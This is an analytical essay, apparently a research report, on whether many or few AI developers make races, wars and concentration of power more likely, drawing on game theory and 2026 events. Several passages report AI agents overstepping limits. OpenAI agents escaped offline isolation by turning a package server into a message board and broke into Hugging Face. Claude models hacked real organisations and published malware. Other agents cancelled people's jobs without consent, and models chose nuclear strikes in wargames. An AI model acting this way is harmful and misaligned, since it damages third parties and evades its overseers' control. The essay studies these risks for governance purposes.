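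The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would be safer with many systems. In a draft on what they call the polarity problem, they imagine that each superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. If one defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a friendly ruler. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be friendly, and people may be able to form coalitions with others. With twenty independent systems, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one is friendly. That helps only if a friendly minority can protect people, and the twenty would almost certainly include hostile systems. The philosophers accept that long wars between AI systems could reverse their conclusion, because people might die as bystanders.

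Their model also shows why many systems might not last. The first one to become powerful eliminates the second if

$$\text{attack time} < \text{lag} + \text{defence time}$$

where the lag is how far the second is behind. With a lag of 60 days and a defence that takes 3 days to prepare, the second system survives only if an attack takes more than 63 days. The model assumes that the two cannot avoid conflict by bargaining, so if readable code did allow them to reach an agreement, more systems might survive than it predicts.

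*Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that a wide range of developers and users would find flaws that a single organisation would miss, and that concentrating AI creates a single point of failure and a tempting target. It also says that many powerful systems could create a continuous risk of attempted takeovers. Both arguments for having many systems depend on the systems being independent of each other.

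### Experiments with AI agents

Researchers have started to test how AI models behave in conflicts and in groups. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides announced an intended action and then secretly chose their real one, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

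The models used tactical nuclear weapons in most of their games: Claude in 86 percent, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and only once. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions. The models' actions matched their announced intentions about 70 percent of the time.

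GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This resembles a commitment problem, because a side that is losing at the deadline has no later chance to recover. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. In every game about rising and declining powers, the models also reasoned about striking before the balance shifted, though one prompt told the rising power that its opportunity might not return.

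AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) objects that no leader would hand a nuclear decision to a machine or blindly follow its advice. US law calls for keeping a human involved in nuclear decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. The objection is strong for nuclear weapons but weaker for cyberattacks and trade disputes, where governments and companies may delegate more. Payne's models also could not read each other's code or make binding promises, so the experiment shows how AI models bargain under the conditions that states face, not whether those abilities would help them do better. Every game had two sides, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether having more sides would be worse.

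*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one AI agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. Each had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. The single agent and the team each ran about 30 times per model.

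With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's catch rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about 1 point. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole system and to fix the harm they found, and these differences accounted for 84 percent of the gap in a statistical analysis. This is close to the volunteer's dilemma. Putting one agent in charge of safety and giving the team a written safety specification closed the gap. But the agents shared a goal and the team always had nine members, so this is weak evidence about rivals or the effect of adding more rivals.

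*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people. In one of its four settings, groups of 4, 8 or 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64 percent of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30 percent when they could message each other and 7 percent when they could not.

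Agents running GPT and Qwen models came closer to conflict, cancelling or cutting back other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Agents running Opus 5 never did this. The choice of model therefore mattered a great deal, even with the same number of agents. As groups grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66 to 10 percent. The scenarios also differed between group sizes, so size may not explain all of the drop.

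*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of whether the number of AI systems affects cooperation. Three language models wrote programs to play games in which each player gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. The games had 4 to 256 players. In a further simulation, users copied whichever kind of program had earned more. In larger groups, selfish programs took over and left everyone worse off.

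| Experiment | Number of systems | Did the number vary? | Could systems make binding promises to rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duclaux and colleagues | 2 | No | Yes |
| Payne | 2 | No | No |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | 1 or 9 on the sepsis task | Only between one agent and a fixed team | No rivals |
| Paliskara and colleagues | 1, 4, 8 or 16 with the shared budget | Yes, but with different scenarios | No |
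| Willis and colleagues | 4 to 256 | Yes | No |

The rules of the games probably explain part of Willis and colleagues' result. In one game, each contribution doubles in value and all the players share it equally, so a contributor gets back half of what it gave in a group of 4 but only 3 percent in a group of 64. Smaller payments to each member also reduced contributions in Isaac and Walker's experiments with people. The programs in Willis and colleagues' games were anonymous and could not negotiate, and selfish players only free-rode on the others. A handful of rival systems that know and can attack one another would face a different problem.

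## Do findings about states apply to AI companies?

Theories of polarity are about states, but frontier AI developers are companies. The theories assume that the actors can use force and form alliances, that no authority stands above them, that their power is visible and changes slowly, and that their number is stable. Most of these assumptions hold for the United States and China but not for the AI companies based there.

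| Assumption | Companies | The United States and China | A fact from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can use force | No, apart from hacking | Yes | The US military used Anthropic's Claude in its operations in Iran |
| No authority stands above them | No | Yes | Anthropic disabled two models within about a day of a US order |
| Their power is visible and changes slowly | No | Not in AI | A model that OpenAI had never released drove a break-in at another company |
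| They can ally | Partly | Yes | Three American companies coordinate against the copying of their models |
| Their number is stable | No | Yes, so far | US chip controls could double the time between Moonshot's major releases |

### Where companies differ from states

AI companies have no armies. Their models can break into computers, which is a limited kind of force, but states control the force that decides wars and can use a company's models to apply it. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that Claude was supporting American operations in Iran while the Pentagon was blacklisting Anthropic.

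Of the assumptions behind findings about states, the lack of a higher authority most clearly fails for AI companies. On June 12, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic thought the order was a misunderstanding but obeyed it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that the company had cut off every customer to be sure of complying. Nobody can give the United States or China an order like that. But no single authority has power over both an American company and a Chinese one, so a dispute between them can easily become a dispute between their governments.

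The assumption that rivals can see each other's power fails for both companies and states. Governments can still count each other's ships and missiles, but Segal points out that it is mainly people inside the companies who know what new models can do. Scores on AI tests can also jump within weeks, whereas the population and industry figures in the Correlates of War data usually take years to change much.

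Companies can form something like an alliance. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set up a mechanism to coordinate against distillation. They have a common opponent, as allied states do, but each would still gain if the others lost their customers.

The number of companies is also easier to change than the number of great powers. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects delays from US chip controls, which suggests that one government's export rule might push a developer away from the frontier. The number of states near the frontier has been steadier. Segal lists the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea among the powers hoping to gain an advantage in some part of the AI industry, but thinks they may never catch up if AI starts to speed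 up its own development.

### Companies inside states

AI companies compete for customers and researchers, often with others in the same country, while their host states compete for power. If two rival states have three frontier companies each, there are 15 pairs of competing companies, nine of which include a company from each state, but only one pair of states that could go to war.

If a fourth company joins the frontier in one of these states, the number of poles stays at two, but the race may speed up. In Gan's main calculations, going from three labs to four shortens the race from 18 months to 15. Powell showed that a rapid shift in power is more dangerous than a slow one, so the shorter race could matter to the rival state.

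For example, suppose the race will lower one state's chance of winning a war by 30 points in total, at a steady rate, and the two governments need six months to agree on new terms. If the race takes 18 months, the chance falls by 10 points every six months. If an extra company shortens the race to 15 months, it falls by 12. Powell's threshold is about 11 points if a war would destroy a tenth of what is at stake, so the extra company would push the states past it without adding a pole. This effect would be weaker if the other state's companies sped up too, since the balance would then shift less.

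A company in a new state adds a pole only if its host is a major military power and can keep the company running even if a rival tries to stop it. France has nuclear weapons and an AI developer, Mistral, but if Mistral reached the frontier using American chips, the United States could threaten to cut off its supply. A small, rich state that could not defend its data centres would not add a pole, and the existing powers might fight over it as they might over Taiwan.

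If the new state does become a pole, the earlier arguments about three powers apply. Two can combine against the third, but destroying one rival's programme removes much less of the danger than it would with only two powers.

The difference between these two cases is larger for a treaty. Take the earlier bargain in which a cheat can seize the whole gain once and a false accusation, with a 5 percent chance a year for each party inspected, ends cooperation. Now suppose that $s$ states share the gains equally, and that each enforces the treaty on its own companies, of which there are $n$ in total. The states can keep the treaty only if their discount factor $d$ satisfies

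$$d \geq \frac{1 - 1/s}{0.95^n}$$

| Arrangement | Companies | Pairs of companies | Pairs of states | Lowest $d$ that keeps the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies in each of two states | 6 | 15 | 1 | 0.68 |
| A fourth company in one of those states | 7 | 21 | 1 | 0.72 |
| A seventh company, in a third state | 7 | 21 | 3 | 0.95 |

With the same seven companies, the treaty is fairly easy to keep between two states and very hard to keep among three. The $d$ required for three states is probably an overestimate, because a state with only one company would be unlikely to receive a third of the gains or to be able to seize all of them. Six companies with no governments above them could not keep this bargain no matter how patient they were, because $d$ would have to exceed 1. Whether the treaty can hold therefore depends heavily on whether states can make their companies obey.

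Vaynman and Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. They argue that limits on AI in general would require inspections that expose military and economic secrets, because civilian and military systems often work alike. The cartel would instead enforce standards that make military systems recognisable, such as watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, including access to government customers and fear of losing valuable markets.

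### Contracts and copying

An AI company that works for its country's armed forces can draw its government into a conflict. Once a model supports military operations, a rival state has a reason to treat the company's data centres as targets. The rival may also assume that the government controls everything the company does. Segal notes that China has spent a decade building a system to move civilian technology into its armed forces, so Chinese officials may expect the United States to do the same.

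The American government has less complete control over its AI companies than that. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline based on the court's opinion. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic's terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24 Hegseth gave the company three days to drop these limits, and it refused. In March the Pentagon declared Claude a supply-chain risk and ordered its removal within 180 days.

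Anthropic's refusal might reassure a rival, but only slightly. The Pentagon can buy from companies that accept its terms, so one company's limits do not bind the state. Similarly, when a single lab in Gan's model shows restraint, the others keep racing.

Copying can also turn a commercial dispute into one between states. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Defense One (2026). By April the complaint had reached Congress and the White House. On April 22, a House committee advanced a bill to sanction foreign copiers, and the White House released a memorandum on copying the next day, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

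In July the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that sanctions were "on the table" (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). The Entity List, which restricts American trade with the organisations on it, was also an option. Beijing then accused the United States of copying Chinese models and of "AI hegemonism", and threatened countermeasures (The News International, *China vs US tech rivalry escalates*, 2026). But the dispute has remained economic. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) found that by October the United States had not put any Chinese company on the Entity List for distillation.

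The effect of copying on the risk of war is unclear. Copying keeps the follower close to the leader, which should make the follower less afraid of a decisive American lead. But it also gives the leader a reason to cut the follower off, and a sudden loss of access could bring that fear back.

### The break-ins of 2026

A company can also cause an international incident without anyone intending it. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they turned a server for software packages into a message board, used it to reach the internet, and shared what they found. Many were looking for answers to test problems that no OpenAI model had solved. The agents ran code on dozens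 of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

OpenAI was slow to understand what its agents were doing. One of its teams saw agents using the message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage on the server in early July did not grasp its importance. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on July 16, but OpenAI did not realize until July 20 that its own agents were responsible.

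Anthropic searched its own records after this disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
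- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed within about an hour. It then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, which it had missed for about seven months.

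Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which models behave in ways their developers don't intend. In September, it withdrew its stronger claims about what the models had believed. It now judged that they had explained away evidence that the targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no sign of concealment or of goals beyond the task. When Anthropic recreated part of the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models.

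Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident that directly involved a government. Britain's AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. If the model had damaged a third country's systems, that country could have blamed the American company, the British government or both.

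Governments have treated the break-ins as a matter for regulators. In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that the EU's AI Office had asked both companies for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the European Commission wants to know whether the models hit any organisations based in the EU. The Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of annual sales, but an exemption for research may mean the law does not cover the incidents.

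The American response was milder. A June executive order had already made government review of new models voluntary, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). When asked about controls after the OpenAI incident, President Trump said he did not want to restrict the companies, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals if He’s Looking at AI Controls*. White House officials later discussed tests of hacking ability with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The June order against Anthropic was much harsher, although the company understood it to concern only a way of bypassing one model's safeguards. American officials may worry more about foreigners using these models than about the models escaping control.

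Both companies admitted what had happened, and the known victims were private organisations. A similar break-in at a Chinese power company, with no admission for weeks, would be far more dangerous. Chinese officials would see only that the attack had come from an American company's computers during a period of rivalry.

The risk of such an accident depends on the number of companies, even if the number of poles stays the same. If each company has a 2 percent chance per year of causing one, the chance of at least one is about 6 percent with three companies and 8 percent with four. If accidental break-ins became common, a government that discovered one would have less reason to assume it was an attack, but a state that did attack could more plausibly call it an accident.

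### Are companies becoming powers themselves?

Segal calls the leading labs "powerful geopolitical actors in their own right". American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times what the federal government spent on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025. The companies also understand their models better than regulators do. Segal quotes the political analyst Ian Bremmer, who argues that technology companies exercise "a form of sovereignty" over digital space. They could set technical standards before governments do, or cut off a weaker state during a dispute over tax or regulation. Segal thinks a lab that achieved superintelligence could launch cyberattacks or even seize power.

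The events of 2026 suggest that a strong state can still command the companies on its territory. A single letter from the US government made Anthropic withdraw a product that it said hundreds of millions of people could use. The government let the company restore its models several weeks later. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

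But it is easier for the government to stop a company than to make it cooperate. Months of negotiation, public attacks and a blacklisting that Anthropic says cost it billions of dollars did not persuade the company to allow its models to be used for autonomous weapons. The courts also limit the government. In August, federal judge Rita Lin struck down a parallel designation as unlawful retaliation. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a risk, which suggests that the military also needed the company.

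A government also cannot stop activity it does not know about, and in July even OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing. For now, the leading companies are much weaker than their host state when it decides to act, but they may be stronger than many small foreign states. Superintelligence could change this by giving a company its own means of force, and theories about states would then apply to companies far more directly.

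### Which findings transfer best?

The models of AI races need no transfer, since their players are already developers. The findings about states can be ranked roughly as follows, from the most applicable to the least:

1. Commitment problems apply to the United States and China almost unchanged. Fearon's and Powell's arguments require two sides that can fight and nobody to enforce their promises. Hidden progress makes the problem worse. Two American companies can usually avoid it by signing a contract that a court will enforce.
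2. Results on cooperation in larger groups apply to both companies and states, because they do not depend on military force. Many of the experiments were about competing firms. The difficulty is deciding whom to count, since a treaty may cover seven companies but need the consent of only two governments.
3. Nuclear deterrence still protects the host states from invasion. It has less bearing on hacking and copying, which fall well below the level at which a government would threaten nuclear war.
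4. Waltz's and Mearsheimer's case for two great powers applies only to the states, so it gives no reason to prefer two companies to five. It is also weaker for AI, because a state may badly misjudge its only rival if the rival's best models are secret. Deutsch and Singer's opposing case has its own problem. They expected ties between rivals to restrain conflict, but the ties between American and Chinese developers have become something to fight about.
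5. The results on coalitions among three powers have little to apply to until a third state reaches the frontier. Companies can gang up on a competitor, but they cannot conquer it and divide its territory.
6. The statistical record of wars transfers worst. It gives conflicting answers even about states, and its measures of power leave out the computing power and unreleased models on which an AI lead depends.

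## Would merging developers, or adding new ones, reduce the danger?

Governments can change how many frontier developers there are. They can merge companies into one national project, fund a new developer, or persuade a rival to stay out of the race. They can also leave the number alone and set the same limit for everyone. Most of these proposals would reduce one danger and increase another:

| Proposal | Race accidents | War between states | Concentration of power |
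|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | Fewer, unless it makes rival states race harder | More likely | Much greater |
| A new multinational developer | More, if it catches up | Unclear | Smaller |
| Leaders share technology with rivals that stay out | Fewer | Less likely, if rivals trust the leader | Greater |
| The same developers under one binding limit | Fewer | Less likely, if both the United States and China join | About the same, though it may protect the leaders |

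Nobody has tried any of these in full, so the entries are judgements. Those about concentration are the most certain and those about war the least.

### One national project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to race to AGI. A single project would stop American companies from racing one another. It could slow down at a dangerous moment without losing customers to a domestic competitor, and the government would have only one organisation to guard.

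Gan's formula gives a rough idea of how much merging labs would help. It calculates the hurdle, which is the reduction in danger a lab needs before it accepts a month's delay. With six equal labs, three in each of two rival countries, the hurdle is 14 percent. If each country merged its labs into one, the hurdle would fall to 5 percent. But Gan modelled companies competing for a market. Two governments competing for dominance might care little about ordinary business, in which case the hurdle would be 8 percent, about the same as for three companies. A merger that also led governments to compete for dominance could therefore lose much of its benefit.

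In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, tentatively opposed merging Western developers into one project. They thought a merger would reduce racing among Western developers but might intensify the race with China. They were also unsure how it would affect security, because a single project is easier to guard but is a more valuable target for spies. Their main objection was that a single project would give a small group enormous power, with no other Western developers to check it. In the earlier example where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have equal computing power, merging the three would cut the effective number of developers from 3.4 to 1.2.

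Katzke and Futerman think a national race to superintelligence risks war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, and damage to democracy at home. They also think the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it expected the other to do the same. The earlier game about military AI became a trust dilemma once the reward for racing alone fell to 2.5. China would probably take a huge American project as proof that the United States had decided to race, and China's best response would then be to race too.

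A single project may also be a more tempting target. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, notes that the size and diversity of the American AI industry already make it hard to attack effectively. Suppose that an attack on any one developer works 40 percent of the time, and that any developer that survived would still gain a decisive advantage. An attacker facing three separate developers would have to succeed against all of them, and the chance of that is 0.4³, or about 6 percent. With the earlier figures for the other variables, attacking a single project would be worthwhile if the risk of nuclear war were below 10 percent. With three developers, the risk would have to be below 1.6 percent.

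But a government could protect its own project better. Mueller expects private companies to resist security measures that make them less efficient, and a national project would have less reason to resist them. If better protection cut an attacker's chance of success from 40 percent to below 6 percent, the merger would make an attack less attractive, though the danger would be greatest before the defences were ready.

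Mueller suggests that even a multinational project without China could reassure Beijing if America's allies seemed likely to restrain the project. Including allies would also spread control among more governments. But they would need a real say in how the project used its models, which the United States might be reluctant to give them.

### A new developer outside the United States and China

Many other countries worry about having no frontier developer. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, propose that mid-sized economies build one together, as European countries did with the aircraft maker Airbus. (Adrien Abecassis of the Paris Peace Forum is not the David Abecassis who wrote about MAIM.) They argue that otherwise these countries must either rely on American or Chinese models, which a foreign government can cut off, or avoid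 those models and risk falling behind economically and militarily.

The first of these fears briefly came true in June 2026 with the American order against Anthropic. Open-weight models would be harder to take away, but Abecassis and colleagues expect governments to stop companies from releasing the most capable ones. If each country had its own developer, they would duplicate expensive infrastructure. Countries that shared a developer could split the cost of training, which does not depend on how many people use the model.

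Such a partnership probably could not catch up. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with 231,000 for China and 1,079,000 for the United States. The European Union plans five sites with more than 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027. Even 500,000 chips as good as Nvidia's B300 would provide only 28 percent of the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic were each expected to control by the end of 2026. By Gan's formula for research progress, a developer with those 500,000 chips would advance about half as fast as either company.

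Abecassis and colleagues reply that DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the frontier while spending less. They add that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the available talent, because it includes people who left those countries long ago and may not want to return. DeepSeek is also an imperfect precedent, because Chinese developers have drawn on American models. A year after the blueprint appeared, the leading models were still all American.

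The partnership would add a competitor to a race that may already be too fast. This is a minor concern while the partnership is far behind, because in Armstrong's model a distant follower puts no pressure on the leader, but it becomes more serious if the partnership succeeds. If the partnership recruited many of its researchers from existing developers, it would also split a limited pool of talent, and in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, splitting resources among more firms leaves less for safety. The partnership might still take fewer risks than its rivals, because its founders would want to sell reliable AI to industries that cannot tolerate errors, and several governments would have to approve a reckless decision.

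The effect on war is harder to judge. A third contender would make destroying one programme less useful. But if the partnership's members sided with Washington in a crisis, China would face one larger rival instead of two. The partnership would also increase demand for Taiwan's chips. The strongest advantage of the partnership is that it would spread control of AI more widely, though some of this may happen anyway. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) predicts that countries that fear dependence will buy alternatives even when these are not cutting-edge.

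### Sharing technology so that others stay out

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain that would reduce the number of racers without a merger. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they do not use it for weapons. In the model, a leader and a laggard accumulate knowledge over many periods of research, and their progress is partly random. The first to build a transformative AI wins a prize and the other suffers a loss, while some discoveries along the way harm both. The leader can offer to share safer technology if the laggard stops pursuing the dangerous kind.

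Money would not work as well. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop paying once the laggard could no longer catch up, and a laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. If the leader paid everything at once, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Sharing technology solves this commitment problem because the laggard can still rejoin the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the deal. Stafford and Trager also find that the bargain can survive when neither side can perfectly observe whether the other is complying.

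The size of the gap matters a great deal. As a much simpler example than their model, suppose winning is worth 100 to either side and the laggard's research otherwise breaks even, so any chance of winning makes racing worthwhile. The leader has safer technology worth 35 to the laggard and would lose 10 by sharing it.

- If the laggard has a 5 percent chance of winning, the leader gains only 5 by removing it from the race, so it does not share.
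- If the chance is 20 percent, the leader gains 20 by giving up 10, and the laggard receives technology worth 35 instead of a race worth 20. Both accept.
- If the chance is 50 percent, racing is worth 50 to the laggard, and the leader has nothing large enough to offer.

The deal works only when the laggard's chance of winning is between 10 and 35 percent. Stafford and Trager likewise find that when the rewards of winning are high, the gap must sometimes be neither too large nor too small. If ordinary AI advances brought little benefit, a distant laggard might give up. But these advances are already valuable, so a laggard has reason to keep researching even if it expects to lose.

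It is hard to tell whether China is within the right range, especially when both countries have unreleased models. President Trump seems to think the American lead is too large to need a bargain. In September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. But Trump did not want to cooperate much further, "because we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The United States has since moved further away from sharing, tightening limits on Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad.

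Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons receive civilian nuclear technology and promise not to build a bomb. About 40 countries have the ability to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. The treaty is not the only reason, because many of these countries also had American or Soviet protection. Sharing civilian technology also carries a risk, since Fuhrmann found that civilian nuclear assistance makes the spread of weapons more likely. The risk may be greater with AI, because a model shared for civilian use may need few changes before an army can use it.

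Mueller also thinks sharing technology can reduce a rival's suspicion but increase its ability to attack. He thinks rewards work best if they continue over time and depend on good behaviour, as they do in Stafford and Trager's bargain.

A deeper problem is that the laggard must let the leader develop the most dangerous technology alone. Many states without nuclear weapons accept that others have them, but no single state has a monopoly on those weapons. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, safer technology would be poor compensation for the laggard, and the leader could stop supplying it after winning. The bargain therefore suits a long race with many useful advances better than one that a single breakthrough would decide.

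### Slowing down together

Keeping the number of developers the same would avoid many of these problems, provided that they all slowed down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to deliberately slow the rate at which the best models improve. Soon after, on September 12, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI would match a commitment by Anthropic involving outside evaluators. Leaders at Google and xAI agreed within about a day, according to *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin).

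Martin compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, because none of them wants to slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. But in a true prisoner's dilemma, each company would race even if it were sure the others had slowed down. If the executives mean what they say, they are closer to a game in which mutual restraint is also an equilibrium. Outside evaluators could then help a lot by giving each company reason to believe the others are keeping their word.

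Investors make restraint harder. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the calls for a slowdown. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale, and on September 28 the company halted the release of a new model. Despite these sacrifices, the industry did not obviously slow down, and the best models kept improving quickly through the autumn. Some of that progress may have come from models already in training in September.

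Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom, but doubts that the industry should police itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for slowing it. A rule that slows every developer equally keeps them in their current order, which suits the leader better than its challengers. That is a good reason not to let the leader write the rule, but it does not make the rule wrong, since the leader's accidents would harm challengers too.

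A slowdown by American companies alone would let Chinese developers at least partly catch up. That might make China less afraid of a decisive American lead and the United States more afraid of a Chinese one. The gap would close less if Chinese progress depends heavily on American models, as tilmanr and Schaeffer suggested.

### Does competition law get in the way?

Amodei wants the US government to waive antitrust law so that companies can coordinate a slowdown. American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors that agree to limit output. An agreement to delay better models closely resembles an agreement to limit output. Shared safety tests carry less legal risk, because companies in many industries set technical standards together while continuing to compete.

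The law treats such agreements with suspicion for good reason. In the laboratory experiments, talking helped firms collude, and a regulator might find it hard to tell a pause that prevents accidents from one that protects profits. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to organise safety talks that needs no exemption.

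European companies have less opportunity to ask for permission in advance. Since 2004, companies there have generally had to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies for an exemption, and Constantin says there is nobody in Europe to ask. A US waiver would not protect American companies from European law.

A merger of the leading companies would face a larger obstacle. Under their 2023 guidelines, American regulators presume that a merger harms competition if it noticeably increases the sum of squared shares, which is also used to calculate the effective number, and leaves the effective number below about 5.6. Only three companies are at the frontier by the strict definition, so any merger between them would probably fail this test unless Congress authorised it.

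A law that limited every company's speed would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) moved in this direction by proposing principles for AI legislation. But Trump opposes such legislation, and Congress has not agreed on any.

### The White House Accord

The most concrete result so far is the Accord that Trump signed on September 29 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Its official name is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, hire independent auditors, and have a board committee review the auditors' reports. Amazon, which Gul counts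 as a contender, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company.

The Accord applies the same duties to all three leading developers, but it is not a common rule that holds them to one binding limit. The White House announced no way to enforce it, and Trump called it "morally binding". It also sets no limit on speed. On the day of the signing, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. In Gan's calculations, requiring more safety work without limiting speed left much of the danger in place.

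The administration has since added a schedule. Its AI task force adopted a charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On December 3 it met the six companies and agreed that by December 31 each would form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. These include controls to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a board review by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the commitments are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

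Auditors could in principle serve as the outside evaluator that Fudenberg and Koh suggested. But the Accord's auditors will report to each company's own board, so a rival may never learn what they find. An internal team's usefulness depends on how much influence it has over management. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored employees' security concerns months before its models broke into Hugging Face.

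The Accord is unlikely to have much effect on war or concentration. If the controls prevent break-ins, they would remove one way for a company to cause an international incident by accident. They would not reassure a Chinese government that fears a deliberate American bid for dominance, because the Accord does not restrain such a bid.

### Rules that cross borders

Vaynman and Volpe propose an AI cartel of states and companies that would keep military AI recognisable, so that rivals could see more of the threats they faced. It would not slow AI or reduce the number of developers. They give the example of long-range missiles and space rockets, which the superpowers initially deployed in similar ways. By the 1970s the two were easy to tell apart, because the missiles were in underground silos while space rockets still stood above ground.

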